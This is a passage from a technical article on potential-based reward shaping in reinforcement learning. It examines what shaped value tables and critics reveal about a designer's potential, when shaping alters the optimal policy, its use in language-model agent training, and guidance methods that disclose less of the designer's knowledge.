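| Optimal action in state 2 | Right | Right | Right |
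| Boltzmann-rational policy: chance of going right in state 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Maximum-entropy policy: chance of going right in state 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Optimal Q-value for going right in state 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Return of the direct route from state 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.459 |
| Chance of preferring the direct route from state 2 to the one from state 1 | 83% | 50% | 73% |
| Chance of preferring one stay in state 2 to an empty fragment | 50% | 17% | 35% |

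The first three rows are the same for all potentials. In the mistaken potential's column, the other rows give these results:

- **Q-value:** 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, the potential of state 2. The same subtraction works in every state.
- **Return:** 0.729 − 0.459 = 0.27, the potential of state 1. Every other episode from state 1 also loses 0.27, so more episodes from there reveal nothing further.
- **Comparison of full episodes:** the 73% corresponds to a difference in return of 0.051. The difference under the task reward is 0.081, so the potential of state 2 must be 0.03 higher than that of state 1. If all episodes started in state 1, comparisons would disclose nothing.
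- **Comparison of fragments:** an empty fragment has a return of zero, so the 35% corresponds to a reward of −0.03 for staying. The earlier calculation from single-step rewards then gives 0.30.

In the corridor, comparisons between single moves can reveal the potential without empty fragments. The shaped reward is 0 for entering the goal from state 4 and −0.1 for staying in state 4, so the comparisons show a difference of 0.1. Under the task reward, the difference would be 1, so shaping must have lowered it by 0.9. The potential lowers the difference by 0.9Φ(4), so Φ(4) is 1.

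Noise in the comparisons helps here because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. Skalse and colleagues note that comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the returns. In the corridor, a judge who makes no mistakes would prefer the direct route from state 2 over the one from state 1, but would prefer the route from state 1 if the learner in state 2 first stayed put for one step. These two answers show only that Φ(2) − Φ(1) lies between 0 and 0.081.

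If the judge also compares lotteries over episodes with known probabilities, the exact difference can be recovered. Skalse and colleagues proved that such preferences determine the reward except for positive scaling, shaping by a potential that is equal at all start states, and arbitrary changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. Knowing R fixes the scale, unless every episode from a given state has the same return.

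### Returns without discounting

The row for returns assumes that the observer sees discounted totals of complete episodes. If an observer instead sees plain, undiscounted sums of the rewards, more of the potential is visible. For an episode that visits s₀, s₁ and so on and ends after T steps in a terminal state, adding up the shaping rewards without discounting gives

shaped total = task total − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})].

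The potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel. With the mistaken potential, the direct route from state 1 has an undiscounted shaped total of 0.51. If the learner stays in state 3 for one extra step, the total falls to 0.42. The task total is 1 in both cases, so the difference of 0.09 must equal 0.1 × Φ(3). This gives Φ(3) = 0.90, even though no episode starts in state 3.

The observer can make this calculation only if they know which states each episode visited. An average over many unknown routes would give only a weighted sum of potentials.

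Episodes that stop before a terminal state can also reveal more, even with discounting, because the return still includes the last state's potential. If an episode starts in state 1 and stops when the learner reaches state 3, the shaped return is 0.81 × 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.459. An observer who already knows Φ(1) can calculate Φ(3) from this return.

### Two learners with the same behaviour and different tables

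Wiewiora's equivalence is between a shaped learner A and an unshaped learner B whose initial Q-values include the potential. After the same experiences, A and B have the same probability of choosing each action next, but their Q-values differ. If both keep trying every action and their Q-values converge, A's converge to Q* − Φ and B's to Q*.

The next table shows the highest Q-value each learner stores in each corridor state with the mistaken potential. In the last two columns, both learners have trained only in states 3 and 4. All of A's initial estimates are zero.

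| State | Φ | A, trained everywhere | B, trained everywhere | A, never in states 1 and 2 | B, never in states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.459 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

An observer who knows V* can recover all four potentials by subtracting the fully trained A's values from it. The fully trained B's values would be the same for any potential, so the observer can't infer anything about the potentials from them.

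The situation is reversed in states where the learner has never acted. Learner A's estimates there are still the initial zeros, but learner B's are still the designer's potentials. An observer could recognise these states in B because all three actions have exactly the same estimate, which is rare after learning.

To interpret A's table, the observer must also know which states A has learned about. With the mistaken potential, a zero in state 3 means the potential equals the optimal value of 0.90, but a zero in state 1 may only mean that A has never been there. Subtracting that zero from V* would then wrongly suggest a potential of 0.729.

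Between these extremes, learner B's estimates mix the potential with experience. An observer who has both learners' tables after the same experiences can still recover Φ exactly by subtracting A's table from B's. This works at every stage of training, even for states neither learner has visited. Li and colleagues call the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. Two separately trained learners will not have the same experiences, so their tables differ by Φ only to the extent that both have converged.

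Learners that behave equivalently can therefore reveal different information about the designer's potential. A released table of Q-values may contain the potential or none of it, depending on whether the designer supplied it as a reward or as a starting estimate. The difference disappears if the release includes only each learner's best action in each state and the learners have learned these actions correctly.

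A learner can also use the potential as an initial estimate and still keep it after training. The neural network version of learner B described earlier adds a fixed Φ(s) to the network's output. The sum converges to Q*, so the network's own output converges to Q* − Φ, and anyone with the complete program also has Φ.

*Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) warns that someone can infer the reward function by repeatedly querying a released value function. If the learner was trained with shaping, that reward function includes the designer's potential.

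### Keeping or discarding the critic

Actor-critic methods such as PPO store the policy and the critic separately, so a designer can release one without the other. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), a paper on generating text with language models, reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO training. Those who train the models often do not save or release the critic.

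If shaping was used, an accurate critic estimates the policy's unshaped value minus the potential, V − Φ. The critic is the most direct record of the potential, and discarding it loses that record. If training has reached a unique optimum, the policy gives no information about the potential.

If the critic is available, an observer can recover the potential without solving the task. The observer runs the released policy from a state many times, averages the discounted task returns and subtracts the critic's estimate. Suppose the policy in state 4 of the corridor goes right half the time and otherwise stays. The state's value v under this policy satisfies v = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9v, so v is about 0.909. An accurate critic trained with the mistaken potential would estimate −0.091, so the observer would recover a potential of 1.00.

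This works for any policy because shaping lowers every policy's value by the same Φ(s). The critic's errors carry over into the recovered potential at their original size, whereas calculating the potential from the reward for staying put multiplies errors by 1/(1 − γ). But the critic may be very inaccurate in states the agent rarely visited during training.

Keeping the critic after training can be useful. *Don't throw away your value model!* uses it to guide a search through possible continuations of a text. But a shaped critic would mislead a search that ranked states only by the critic's estimates. In the corridor, the optimal policy's critic gives 0.51 for state 2 and 0 for state 4, although state 4 is closer to the goal.

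Including the shaping rewards corrects this. From state 3, moving left is then worth −0.63 + 0.9 × 0.51 = −0.171 and moving right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the search goes right. The designer can instead add Φ back to the critic's estimates before releasing the critic. The released values are then those of the original task and, if accurate, reveal nothing more about the potential.

The policy and the value estimate are harder to separate if they share a neural network. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026), which trains a small policy to adjust how a language model generates text, gives a PPO objective in which the two have the same parameters. When layers are shared, training the critic to predict V − Φ affects layers that the policy also uses, and removing the critic's final layer would leave them in place.

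Policy invariance applies to the action probabilities a network produces, and many different sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. The shared layers might therefore retain information about the potential Φ even if the policy is optimal. To test this, researchers could train a small model to predict Φ from the activity of the shared layers, and compare its accuracy with that of the same kind of model applied to a network trained without shaping. The comparison is necessary because a Φ close to V* could be predictable from what any network learns about the task.

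## When the potential changes the final policy

A shaped learner can end up with a poor policy for two reasons. Training may stop before it reaches an optimum, as in the SimpleCrossing runs that got stuck in loops. In that case, more training or a better algorithm might still find the right policy. The shaping reward may also violate one of the theorem's conditions, so that the shaped task has a different optimal policy. More training then brings the learner closer to the wrong policy, which depends partly on the designer's value estimates.

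### Terminal states and time limits

If a terminal state has a nonzero potential, entering it gives the learner an extra reward of γΦ that no later step subtracts, so the designer's estimate works like a task reward.

For example, suppose the corridor has a second exit, to the left of state 1, with a reward of 0.5. The goal is worth 0.729 from state 1, so going right is optimal. A designer who thinks both exits are equally good gives each a potential of 1. This raises the reward for the left exit to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the reward for the goal to 1.9. The goal is now worth 0.729 × 1.9, or about 1.39, from state 1, so going left becomes optimal. The same mistaken belief could not have changed the optimal policy if it had affected only the potentials of states 1 to 4.

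Grześ (2017) extended potential-based shaping to episodes of limited length. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that in such tasks the last state's potential stays in the total reward as the term γᵀΦ(s_T) unless the designer removes it, for instance by setting that potential to zero.

Suppose a learner in state 1 of the original corridor can make only two moves. It cannot reach the goal, so every policy has a task return of zero. The shaped return contains 0.81Φ(s₂), where s₂ is the state after the second move, so the learner's choice of policy depends only on the designer's estimates. With the mistaken potentials of 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00, it goes to state 3, the highest-rated state it can reach.

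Changing the final policy can be useful. If Φ = V*, the leftover γᵀV*(s_T) is what the learner would earn by continuing optimally, so the learner behaves as if there were no time limit. But if the designer swaps the values of states 3 and 4 in Φ, a learner with three moves will stop in state 3.

Removing the leftover can cause other problems in long episodes. A method called PBIM adds arbitrary bonuses to the reward during the episode and subtracts their discounted total on the last step. Because discounting shrinks that last reward, the method has to divide the amount subtracted by γ raised to the number of earlier steps. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this makes the amount about 23,000 times larger. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and neither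 ever scored a point. PBIM preserves the optimal policy in theory, so the failure was in training.

### A learner with a different discount factor

The shaping formula has to use the learner's own discount factor. Suppose the designer computes F with γ, but the learner discounts by γ'. We can split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s').

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping for this learner, so only the leftover term (γ − γ')Φ(s') can change its optimal policy. If the learner's discount factor γ' is larger than the formula's γ, this term is negative wherever the potential is positive, so the learner loses reward for entering states the designer rated highly.

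Suppose we raise the reward of the corridor's left exit to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving by that exit is optimal in state 1, because the goal is worth only 0.729 from there. A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 should go right, since the goal is worth 0.970 to it. Suppose also that the designer uses the optimal values for a discount factor of 0.9 as potentials, which are 0.8, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 for states 1 to 4, with zero at both exits.

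| Discounted total from state 1 for the patient learner | Left exit | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.8 | 0.970 |
| Leftover from shaping | 0 | −0.241 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.729 |

The patient learner now goes left, and its totals match those of a learner with a discount factor of 0.9. When Φ is the optimal value function for the designer's discount factor γ, the expected shaped reward is zero for every action that is optimal under γ and negative for all others. Whatever its own discount factor, a learner can't expect a return above zero, so it adopts the policy that is optimal under γ.

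A learner that discounts future rewards more heavily than the formula assumes has the opposite problem, because it earns a bonus for remaining in highly rated states. This happens when a designer leaves the discount out of the formula and uses F = Φ(s') − Φ(s). In the original corridor, staying in state 4 then earns 0 and entering the goal earns 1 − Φ(4). If the designer rates state 4 at 1.1, slightly too high, entering the goal earns −0.1 and the learner will stay outside it forever.

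### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potential may change during training if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t).

The shaping reward adds a state's potential when the learner arrives and subtracts the same number when it leaves, so the terms still cancel.

Shaping can distort the policy if a program updates the potential first and then uses the new version for both states. On leaving s_t, the program subtracts Φ_{t+1}(s_t) instead of Φ_t(s_t), which leaves an extra Φ_t(s_t) − Φ_{t+1}(s_t) in the reward at each step. Suppose the designer corrects the potential of state 2 from 0.30 to 0.81 while the learner is there. The reward for entering used the old potential, but the deduction for leaving uses the new one, so the learner loses 0.51 because of the correction. If the potential eventually settles, the extra terms disappear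 and later training can undo their effect, but if it keeps changing, they may continue to distort the policy.

Stored experience can cause a similar mismatch, because the old rewards were computed from potentials that the designer has since revised. Bahrpeyma's survey examines when guarantees still hold in systems that reuse stored experience, learn from their own value estimates or normalise rewards. According to the survey, it is still unclear how fast a shaping reward can adapt without destabilising the learner.

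### Potentials that depend on actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, so that a designer can recommend an action directly. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the learner's next action. For any fixed policy, the sum then gives

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, it lowers Q-values within a state most for the actions the designer recommends. The learner therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before comparing actions.

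Suppose the designer of the corridor gives a potential of 0.3 to moving right from state 2 and zero to everything else. If the learner goes right everywhere, the Q-value of moving right from state 2 is 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51, while the Q-value of staying there once is 0.729, so staying looks better without a correction. The learner gains 0.27 for staying because its policy is to go right next, and it loses 0.3 when it goes right. It can therefore increase its total by postponing the recommended move, and it will face the same choice on the next step. Adding 0.3 back to the Q-value of moving right restores the correct order.

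### The dispute over arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to reward actions than to assign potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage one action in two different states. If she gives the action a potential of 1 in both states, and it leads from one to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so her advice has no effect on that transition.

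They proposed a method that accepts any bonus R†(s, a) and converts it into a potential. While the learner is learning the task, it also learns a second value function Φ for the negated bonus, −R†. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

and rearranging gives

γE[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

The left-hand side is the expected shaping reward, so on average the learner receives exactly the expert's bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method also preserves the optimal policy. In their proof, the shaping terms cancel to leave −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If Φ starts at zero, the learner would therefore need no correction when it chooses actions.

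Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in this proof. An action's Q-value counts rewards from the time t when the learner takes the action, so the term left after the cancellation is −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time. Φ₀ is correct only for the first action of training. Starting Φ at zero does not help, because it moves away from zero as it is trained on the bonus.

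The 1999 theorem also shows that if the learner receives R† on average, and R† can be any bonus, the method cannot preserve the optimal policy in every task. In the corridor, converting the bonus of 0.3 for moving right would eventually give the learner that same bonus, so moving back and forth would again be optimal.

The problem had not shown up in the original experiments. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded every move right or down. A learner given this bonus directly stopped pursuing the goal as it discovered loops, but one given the converted bonus learned faster than a learner without advice. The method also did best in a pole-balancing task. But the advice was good in both tasks, and Φ may not have converged within the 100 episodes of each run, in which case the bonus had not yet had its full effect.

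Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the benefit of good advice, then tried bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid. Reaching the goal earned 1, the discount factor was 0.3, and the expert gave a bonus of 1 for every move away from the goal. The learner did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. More training would not have helped, because from a cell next to the goal, entering the goal earns 1, while moving away and back forever earns 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, once the learner receives the full bonus.

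Their first repair adds the current potential Φ_t back when the learner chooses an action. This version found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative. Adding Φ_t back therefore lowers a recommended action's value by more than the earlier shaping rewards raised it, because those rewards used less negative potentials.

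Their second repair, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the task reward and Φ from the negated bonus, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero during training, so the advice guides early exploration but has no direct part in the final policy. PIES found the optimal policy with both good and bad advice, and good advice sped up learning. However, the best fading time depended on the advice. In the small grid, it was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good, so a designer who does not know the advice's quality cannot choose between them in advance.

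### Correcting a bonus only where it misleads

A designer can also make the advice safe without fading it out. Forbes and colleagues start from the two conditions for policy invariance: actions that are optimal in the task must remain equally good, and all other actions must remain worse. A bonus can meet both conditions even if its total depends on the learner's actions. Their method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when it would break one of these conditions.

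In the corridor, their formula leaves the harmless bonus of 0.2 for moving right unchanged. With a bonus of 0.3, it adds only a penalty slightly above 0.023 for moving left from state 4. Moving back and forth between states 3 and 4 is then worth slightly less than the 1.3 the learner earns by entering the goal.

This calculation uses the optimal values, which a learner does not have. The practical version of ADOPS instead uses two sets of value estimates for the learner's current policy, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy if changing its action in a single state would give a preferable policy. If the estimates are wrong, the bonus can still change the final policy.

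Forbes and colleagues compared these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, using a bonus for unfamiliar situations. PIES performed well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. After that, PIES was training on the task reward alone, so its objective was correct, but the learner still failed to reach a good policy. All versions of ADOPS scored higher than PIES. The best one, which phases in its corrections gradually, also scored higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038).

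Bahrpeyma's survey separates methods in which a designer adds rewards to the task from methods that replace the reward or guide the learner in some other way. PIES guides the learner without changing the reward. Some recent methods for training language models also use differences in potential outside the reward, where the theorem does not apply.

### Potential differences in language-model training

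Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained language models to carry out tasks on websites. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided each task into subgoals, such as opening a page and then selecting an item. A neural network learned to predict progress P, a number between 0 and 1 based on how many subgoals the agent had completed. The shaping reward is α[P(s') − P(s)], where α sets its size. The potential therefore encodes a language model's estimate of the steps a task requires.

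This reward departs from the theorem because it has no discount factor, the network keeps changing during training, and progress ends near 1 on successful runs instead of returning to zero. Without discounting, and with a fixed network, an agent's total reward is its success plus α times its final progress, minus a constant. If α is 1, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise gets halfway averages 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, before subtracting the constant. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time and otherwise reaches a progress of 0.9 averages about 0.55 + 0.96 = 1.51, so the agent that succeeds less often gets the higher shaped reward.

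Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods like theirs relax the guarantee, but argue that the final target stays the same because the main critic learns only from success or failure. But the policy trains on advantages that include the shaping rewards, and a critic that learns V instead of V − Φ does not cancel their effect.

About 79% of the runs that completed all the subgoals succeeded, but only 60% of successful runs had completed them all, so the potential may undervalue other valid routes. On 165 web tasks, training with the subgoal rewards raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 31% to 43%. Without those rewards, the success rate levelled off near 35%.

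*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to score each step a language model writes. Every step of a correct proof scores 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05 and all later ones score −0.1. The paper describes these scores as a rough signal of whether the proof so far can still be completed.

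The paper writes the scores as differences in potential by setting the potential at the end of each proof to zero and working backwards. This is possible for any sequence of rewards because each proof gets its own potential. A correct proof with three steps gives the starting state a potential of −3. A failed attempt to prove the same statement, with scores of −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, gives it 0.25. The shaping theorem requires both attempts to use the same potential, and the paper claims no formal guarantee. The method also applies each score to its own step without adding up later ones, so the potentials cannot cancel.

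With 64 attempts per problem, the model trained with step scores solved 59.2% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, compared with 57.9% for the model trained only on the final result. On a second set, ProofNet, both models solved 19%. With 32 attempts, the step scores helped on both sets. They cannot identify a valid step that doesn't advance the proof, because the checker finds no error in it.

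*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes potentials from the agent's own results. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the potential of an observation is the average return that followed it. A useful action in a failed attempt can then get credit if it led to a situation from which other attempts succeeded. In one household task, opening a cabinet earned more credit than walking to it again, although both attempts failed.

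The method takes the change in potential after each action, standardises it across actions taken from the same observation, and adds the result to the action's advantage. Φ(s) is the same for all these actions, so it drops out and the comparison depends only on where each action led. The potential therefore serves as a value estimate for the current policy. Zheng and colleagues state that this use lacks the policy invariance of reward shaping. They recalculate the potentials for each group of attempts, allow different discount factors for returns and potentials, and treat situations with the same text as identical. An agent at a cabinet may see the same text whether or not it has heated the mug it has to put there, and the potential would average the two cases. Zheng and colleagues report strong results in household and shopping tasks with negligible extra computation during training.

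### Telling a changed task from unfinished training

A higher success rate shows that shaping helped during training, but the best policy for the shaped reward may still not be the best for the task. Researchers could test for this without knowing either policy by measuring the task and shaped returns of two saved versions of an agent from the same start states. Under valid shaping with fixed state potentials, every policy's shaped return from a given start state is lower than its task return by the same amount, Φ(s₀). If the version with the higher task return reliably has the lower shaped return, the shaping has changed the task.

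The test must use the learner's own discount factor and complete episodes. With undiscounted totals, it would have wrongly flagged the valid potential in SimpleCrossing. For the web agents, researchers could compare success rates with the sum of success and α times final progress.

The theorem-proving method and PGPO add their scores directly to the advantages, so they have no shaped return to compare. Researchers could instead start from a strong policy and train one copy with the scores and another on final results alone. If only the copy trained with the scores repeatedly became less successful, the scores would be moving it away from a better policy it already had.

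## Guidance that discloses less of the designer's knowledge

A designer may want to speed up training without revealing how they value each state. A simple argument suggests that this is impossible. Suppose a learner can move to state x or state y and cannot tell which is better. The potentials help it choose only if the better state tends to have the higher potential, and in that case anyone who sees both potentials learns something about V*. If the potentials are independent of V* given what the learner already knows, choosing the state with the higher potential is no better on average than choosing at random.

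This argument is correct about pointing the learner towards better states, but it doesn't rule out a potential that speeds up learning in some other way, or one whose information about V* comes from someone other than the designer.

### Help without a ranking

If the designer gives every non-terminal state the same potential c, each move between such states earns a shaping reward of (γ − 1)c, and each move into a terminal state earns −c. This potential ranks no state above another, but a Q-learner behaves as if its starting estimates were all higher by c.

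In the corridor, a potential of 1 in all four states gives every move a reward of −0.1, except the move into the goal, which earns 1 − 1 = 0. Without shaping, a greedy learner that starts in state 1 with estimates of zero and breaks ties at random needs three tries on average to move right for the first time, because its estimates stay at zero. With shaping, its estimate for each action it tries drops below zero, so it switches to an untried action and needs two tries on average and at most three.

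A potential of −1 has the opposite effect. Every move earns 0.1, so if the learner happens to stay put first, it keeps staying put until random exploration interrupts it. Going right is still optimal in both cases.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, studied the same effect by shifting every reward by a constant. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, subtracting a constant made Q-learning much faster, and it beat a method that gives bonuses for rarely visited states. They explain that a learner must visit a new state before it can receive such a bonus, whereas optimistic starting values make untried actions attractive beforehand. Adding a positive constant makes a learner cautious, which they found useful for learning from a fixed set of records, where the learner cannot test whether an unfamiliar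 action is as good as it looks.

A constant reward shift matches a constant potential only if the task never ends. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues leave out the correction at terminal states, so their shift can change the optimal policy. In the corridor with a second exit worth 0.5 to the left of state 1, subtracting 0.1 from every reward makes the left exit worth 0.4 from state 1 and the goal only about 0.385, because the longer route collects more penalties. With a constant potential of 1, both routes lose exactly 1, so the goal remains better.

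To make the learner optimistic everywhere, the constant c must be at least as large as the highest optimal value, so the designer's choice of c may reveal a belief about the best possible return. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) avoids this disclosure with a method that divides all rewards by the size of the first one the learner receives and then adds γ − 1, which corresponds to a potential of 1. When an episode ends, the method treats the learner as if it went on receiving γ − 1 for the remaining steps.

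A potential can therefore help without ranking states. But optimism works by making the learner try everything, which is of little use to a robot arm with practically unlimited possible movements. The remaining options still rank states to some degree, but change who supplies the ranking or how precisely the learner receives it.

| Potential | What ranks the states | What it discloses about the designer |
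|---|---|---|
| Constant | Nothing | At most a guess about the highest return |
| The learner's own estimates | The learner's experience | The choice of a scale |
| A function of the observation | The designer's choice of a quantity | Which observable quantity the designer thinks useful |
| A vision-language model's scores | The model's comparisons of images | The description of the goal, indirectly |
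| Demonstrations | The demonstrator's behaviour | The choice of demonstrations |
| The designer's potential plus noise | The designer's estimates, with added errors | A blurred version of those estimates |

### The learner's own estimates

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the learner's current value estimates as the potential. At training step n,

Φₙ(s) = η max Qₙ(s, a),

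where the maximum runs over the actions and the designer chooses only the scale η. They proved that a learner with a table of values converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential then settles at ηV*/(1 + η) and the shaped values at V*/(1 + η). Anyone who can solve the task could calculate both from η, so the final potential contains none of the designer's estimates.

For the simplest method of learning state values, a line of algebra shows what the shaping does. With a learning rate α, the change in V(s) after one step is

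α[R + γηV(s') − ηV(s) + γV(s') − V(s)] = α(1 + η)[R/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)].

The learner takes larger steps towards a task with smaller rewards, and nothing else changes. When the method learns Q-values, a positive η also lowers the estimates of actions already rated worse than the best one. In both cases, the potential amplifies what the learner has already found. In the corridor, a learner with starting estimates of zero would receive no shaping reward until it first reached the goal.

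Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method on 40 Atari games, with 10 million training steps per run. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling in five of them, and fell in six. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. However, the comparison for each game used whichever of six non-zero scales had the best average over five runs. Because those averages are noisy, picking the best one makes the gains look larger than they are.

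The scales in these experiments ran from 0.5 to 10, and a scale of about 2 worked best overall. With γ = 0.99, the convergence proof covers positive scales only up to about 0.005, so it does not explain why the method worked. On simpler control tasks, the method improved learning in Pendulum, where the learner swings up a pole. It helped at most slightly in Hopper, where the learner controls a one-legged robot, and did not help significantly in Humanoid. Negative scales made learning worse in all the tests with neural networks.

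### Potentials computed from the observation

A designer can also restrict the potential to quantities the learner already observes. In Cart Pole, Müller and Kudenko used the angle of the pole and set the potential higher the closer the pole is to vertical. The learner observes the angle at every step, so the potential gives it no new facts about its current state. The potential does disclose that the designer considers an upright pole a good sign and did not account for the limits of the track.

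The MiniGrid potentials discussed earlier do give agents hidden information, because the designers computed them from the full map. A potential based only on what the agent can see could reward the agent for approaching an opening only once that opening was visible. This would withhold the map, but agents would lose the guidance that helped them find openings they could not yet see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test such a potential, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

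### A vision-language model's judgement

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026) replaces the designer's ranking with that of a vision-language model. The designer writes a short description of the goal. The learner first explores without guidance, and the system collects images of what happens. The rest of the method repeats the following steps:

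1. The system picks pairs of images at random and asks the model what they have in common, how they differ with regard to the goal, and which is closer to it. The model may also express no preference.
2. A neural network learns a score r for each image, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)].
3. The system squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential.
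4. The learner continues training with the new potential, and the system recalculates the shaping rewards in its stored experience.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so the size of the numbers does not reflect anyone's value estimates. Only their order and relative spacing come from the model.

The experiments used two small open-weight models and seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method in each task. Learning was faster in all seven tasks than with the task reward alone. Labels were most accurate for two simulated kitchen tasks, opening a microwave (75%) and turning on a burner (70%). But learning was slower and less reliable in these than in the simpler tasks, because the kitchen robot has more joints and objects to control. Label accuracy alone therefore does not predict how much a potential will help.

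Someone who recovered this potential would mainly learn about the model's judgement. For example, one of the models chose the second image in at least 80% of pairs, whatever the images showed. The paper suggests that the model had trouble with the door because it was solid black and had an unusual handle. An observer who took the potential for the designer's own estimate would wrongly conclude that the designer could not tell an open door from a closed one.

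The designers still put some of their knowledge into the potential through the descriptions. They extended the light switch description to say that the switch was on a panel above the stove, and they specified which burner they meant. Designers will tend to give a model more of their knowledge this way when it needs more help with a task.

Potentials also limit the harm from the model's mistakes. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, learns a reward directly from the same kind of labels. Adding that reward to the task reward interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

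Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write reward code that did not have to come from a potential. In DoorKey-8×8, where an agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the first version of the code and 97.6% after the model had revised it using results from short training runs. In LavaGap, the agents did better without shaping (64.4%) than with either version (38.2% and 54.4%). One DoorKey program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. This reward, meant to encourage useful behaviour, changed the task itself, which no potential-based reward could have done.

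### Demonstrations and earlier policies

Designers can also build a potential from recorded behaviour. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) estimates state values from demonstrations of one task and uses them as a first guess at V* in a related one. Estimates for states far from the demonstrations would be unreliable, so the method trains them towards zero, which discourages the learner from exploring those states.

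A potential built from demonstrations shows where the demonstrator went. Suppose a learner can reach a goal worth 1 by going through x or through y, and the demonstrator always went through x. The potential might then be 1 at x and 0 at y, even though both states are equally good. An observer who reads the zero as a value estimate will wrongly conclude that y is worthless, when the zero only means that no demonstration passed through y.

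*D-Shape* (2022) discloses the demonstration more directly. It adds a goal from the demonstrated path to the learner's description of the state, and uses potential-based rewards for reaching goals to draw the learner towards that path. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) takes its demonstrations from video. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) trains the potential with generative models, which learn what behaviour is typical of the demonstrations. A high potential then indicates that an action is typical of the demonstrator, who may have been mistaken. The potential guides the learner but does not prevent it from finding a better policy.

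The demonstrator may also be another program. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, trained one learner on the standard Mountain Car task and used its policy to guide another on a three-dimensional version. They rewarded the second learner for choosing the action the first would have chosen, and converted this bonus into a potential using the method for arbitrary advice whose proof was later found to be wrong. Over 100 trials, the guidance sped up learning on average, even when the first learner had trained for only 25 episodes and its policy was still far from optimal. With that same early policy, a rival method in which the second learner sometimes copied the first did worse than no transfer.

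A designer can help a learner while revealing almost nothing about their own value estimates by deriving the guidance from a trained policy. Suppose the designer privately trains a first learner with the potential Φ until it reaches a unique optimal policy, then builds a second potential from that policy alone. By policy invariance, the first policy contains no information about Φ beyond what the task already implies, so neither does the second potential. The second potential can still guide another learner. This method requires solving the task first, so it makes sense only if the designer will train many learners on that task or similar ones.

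### Passing on only the order of the states

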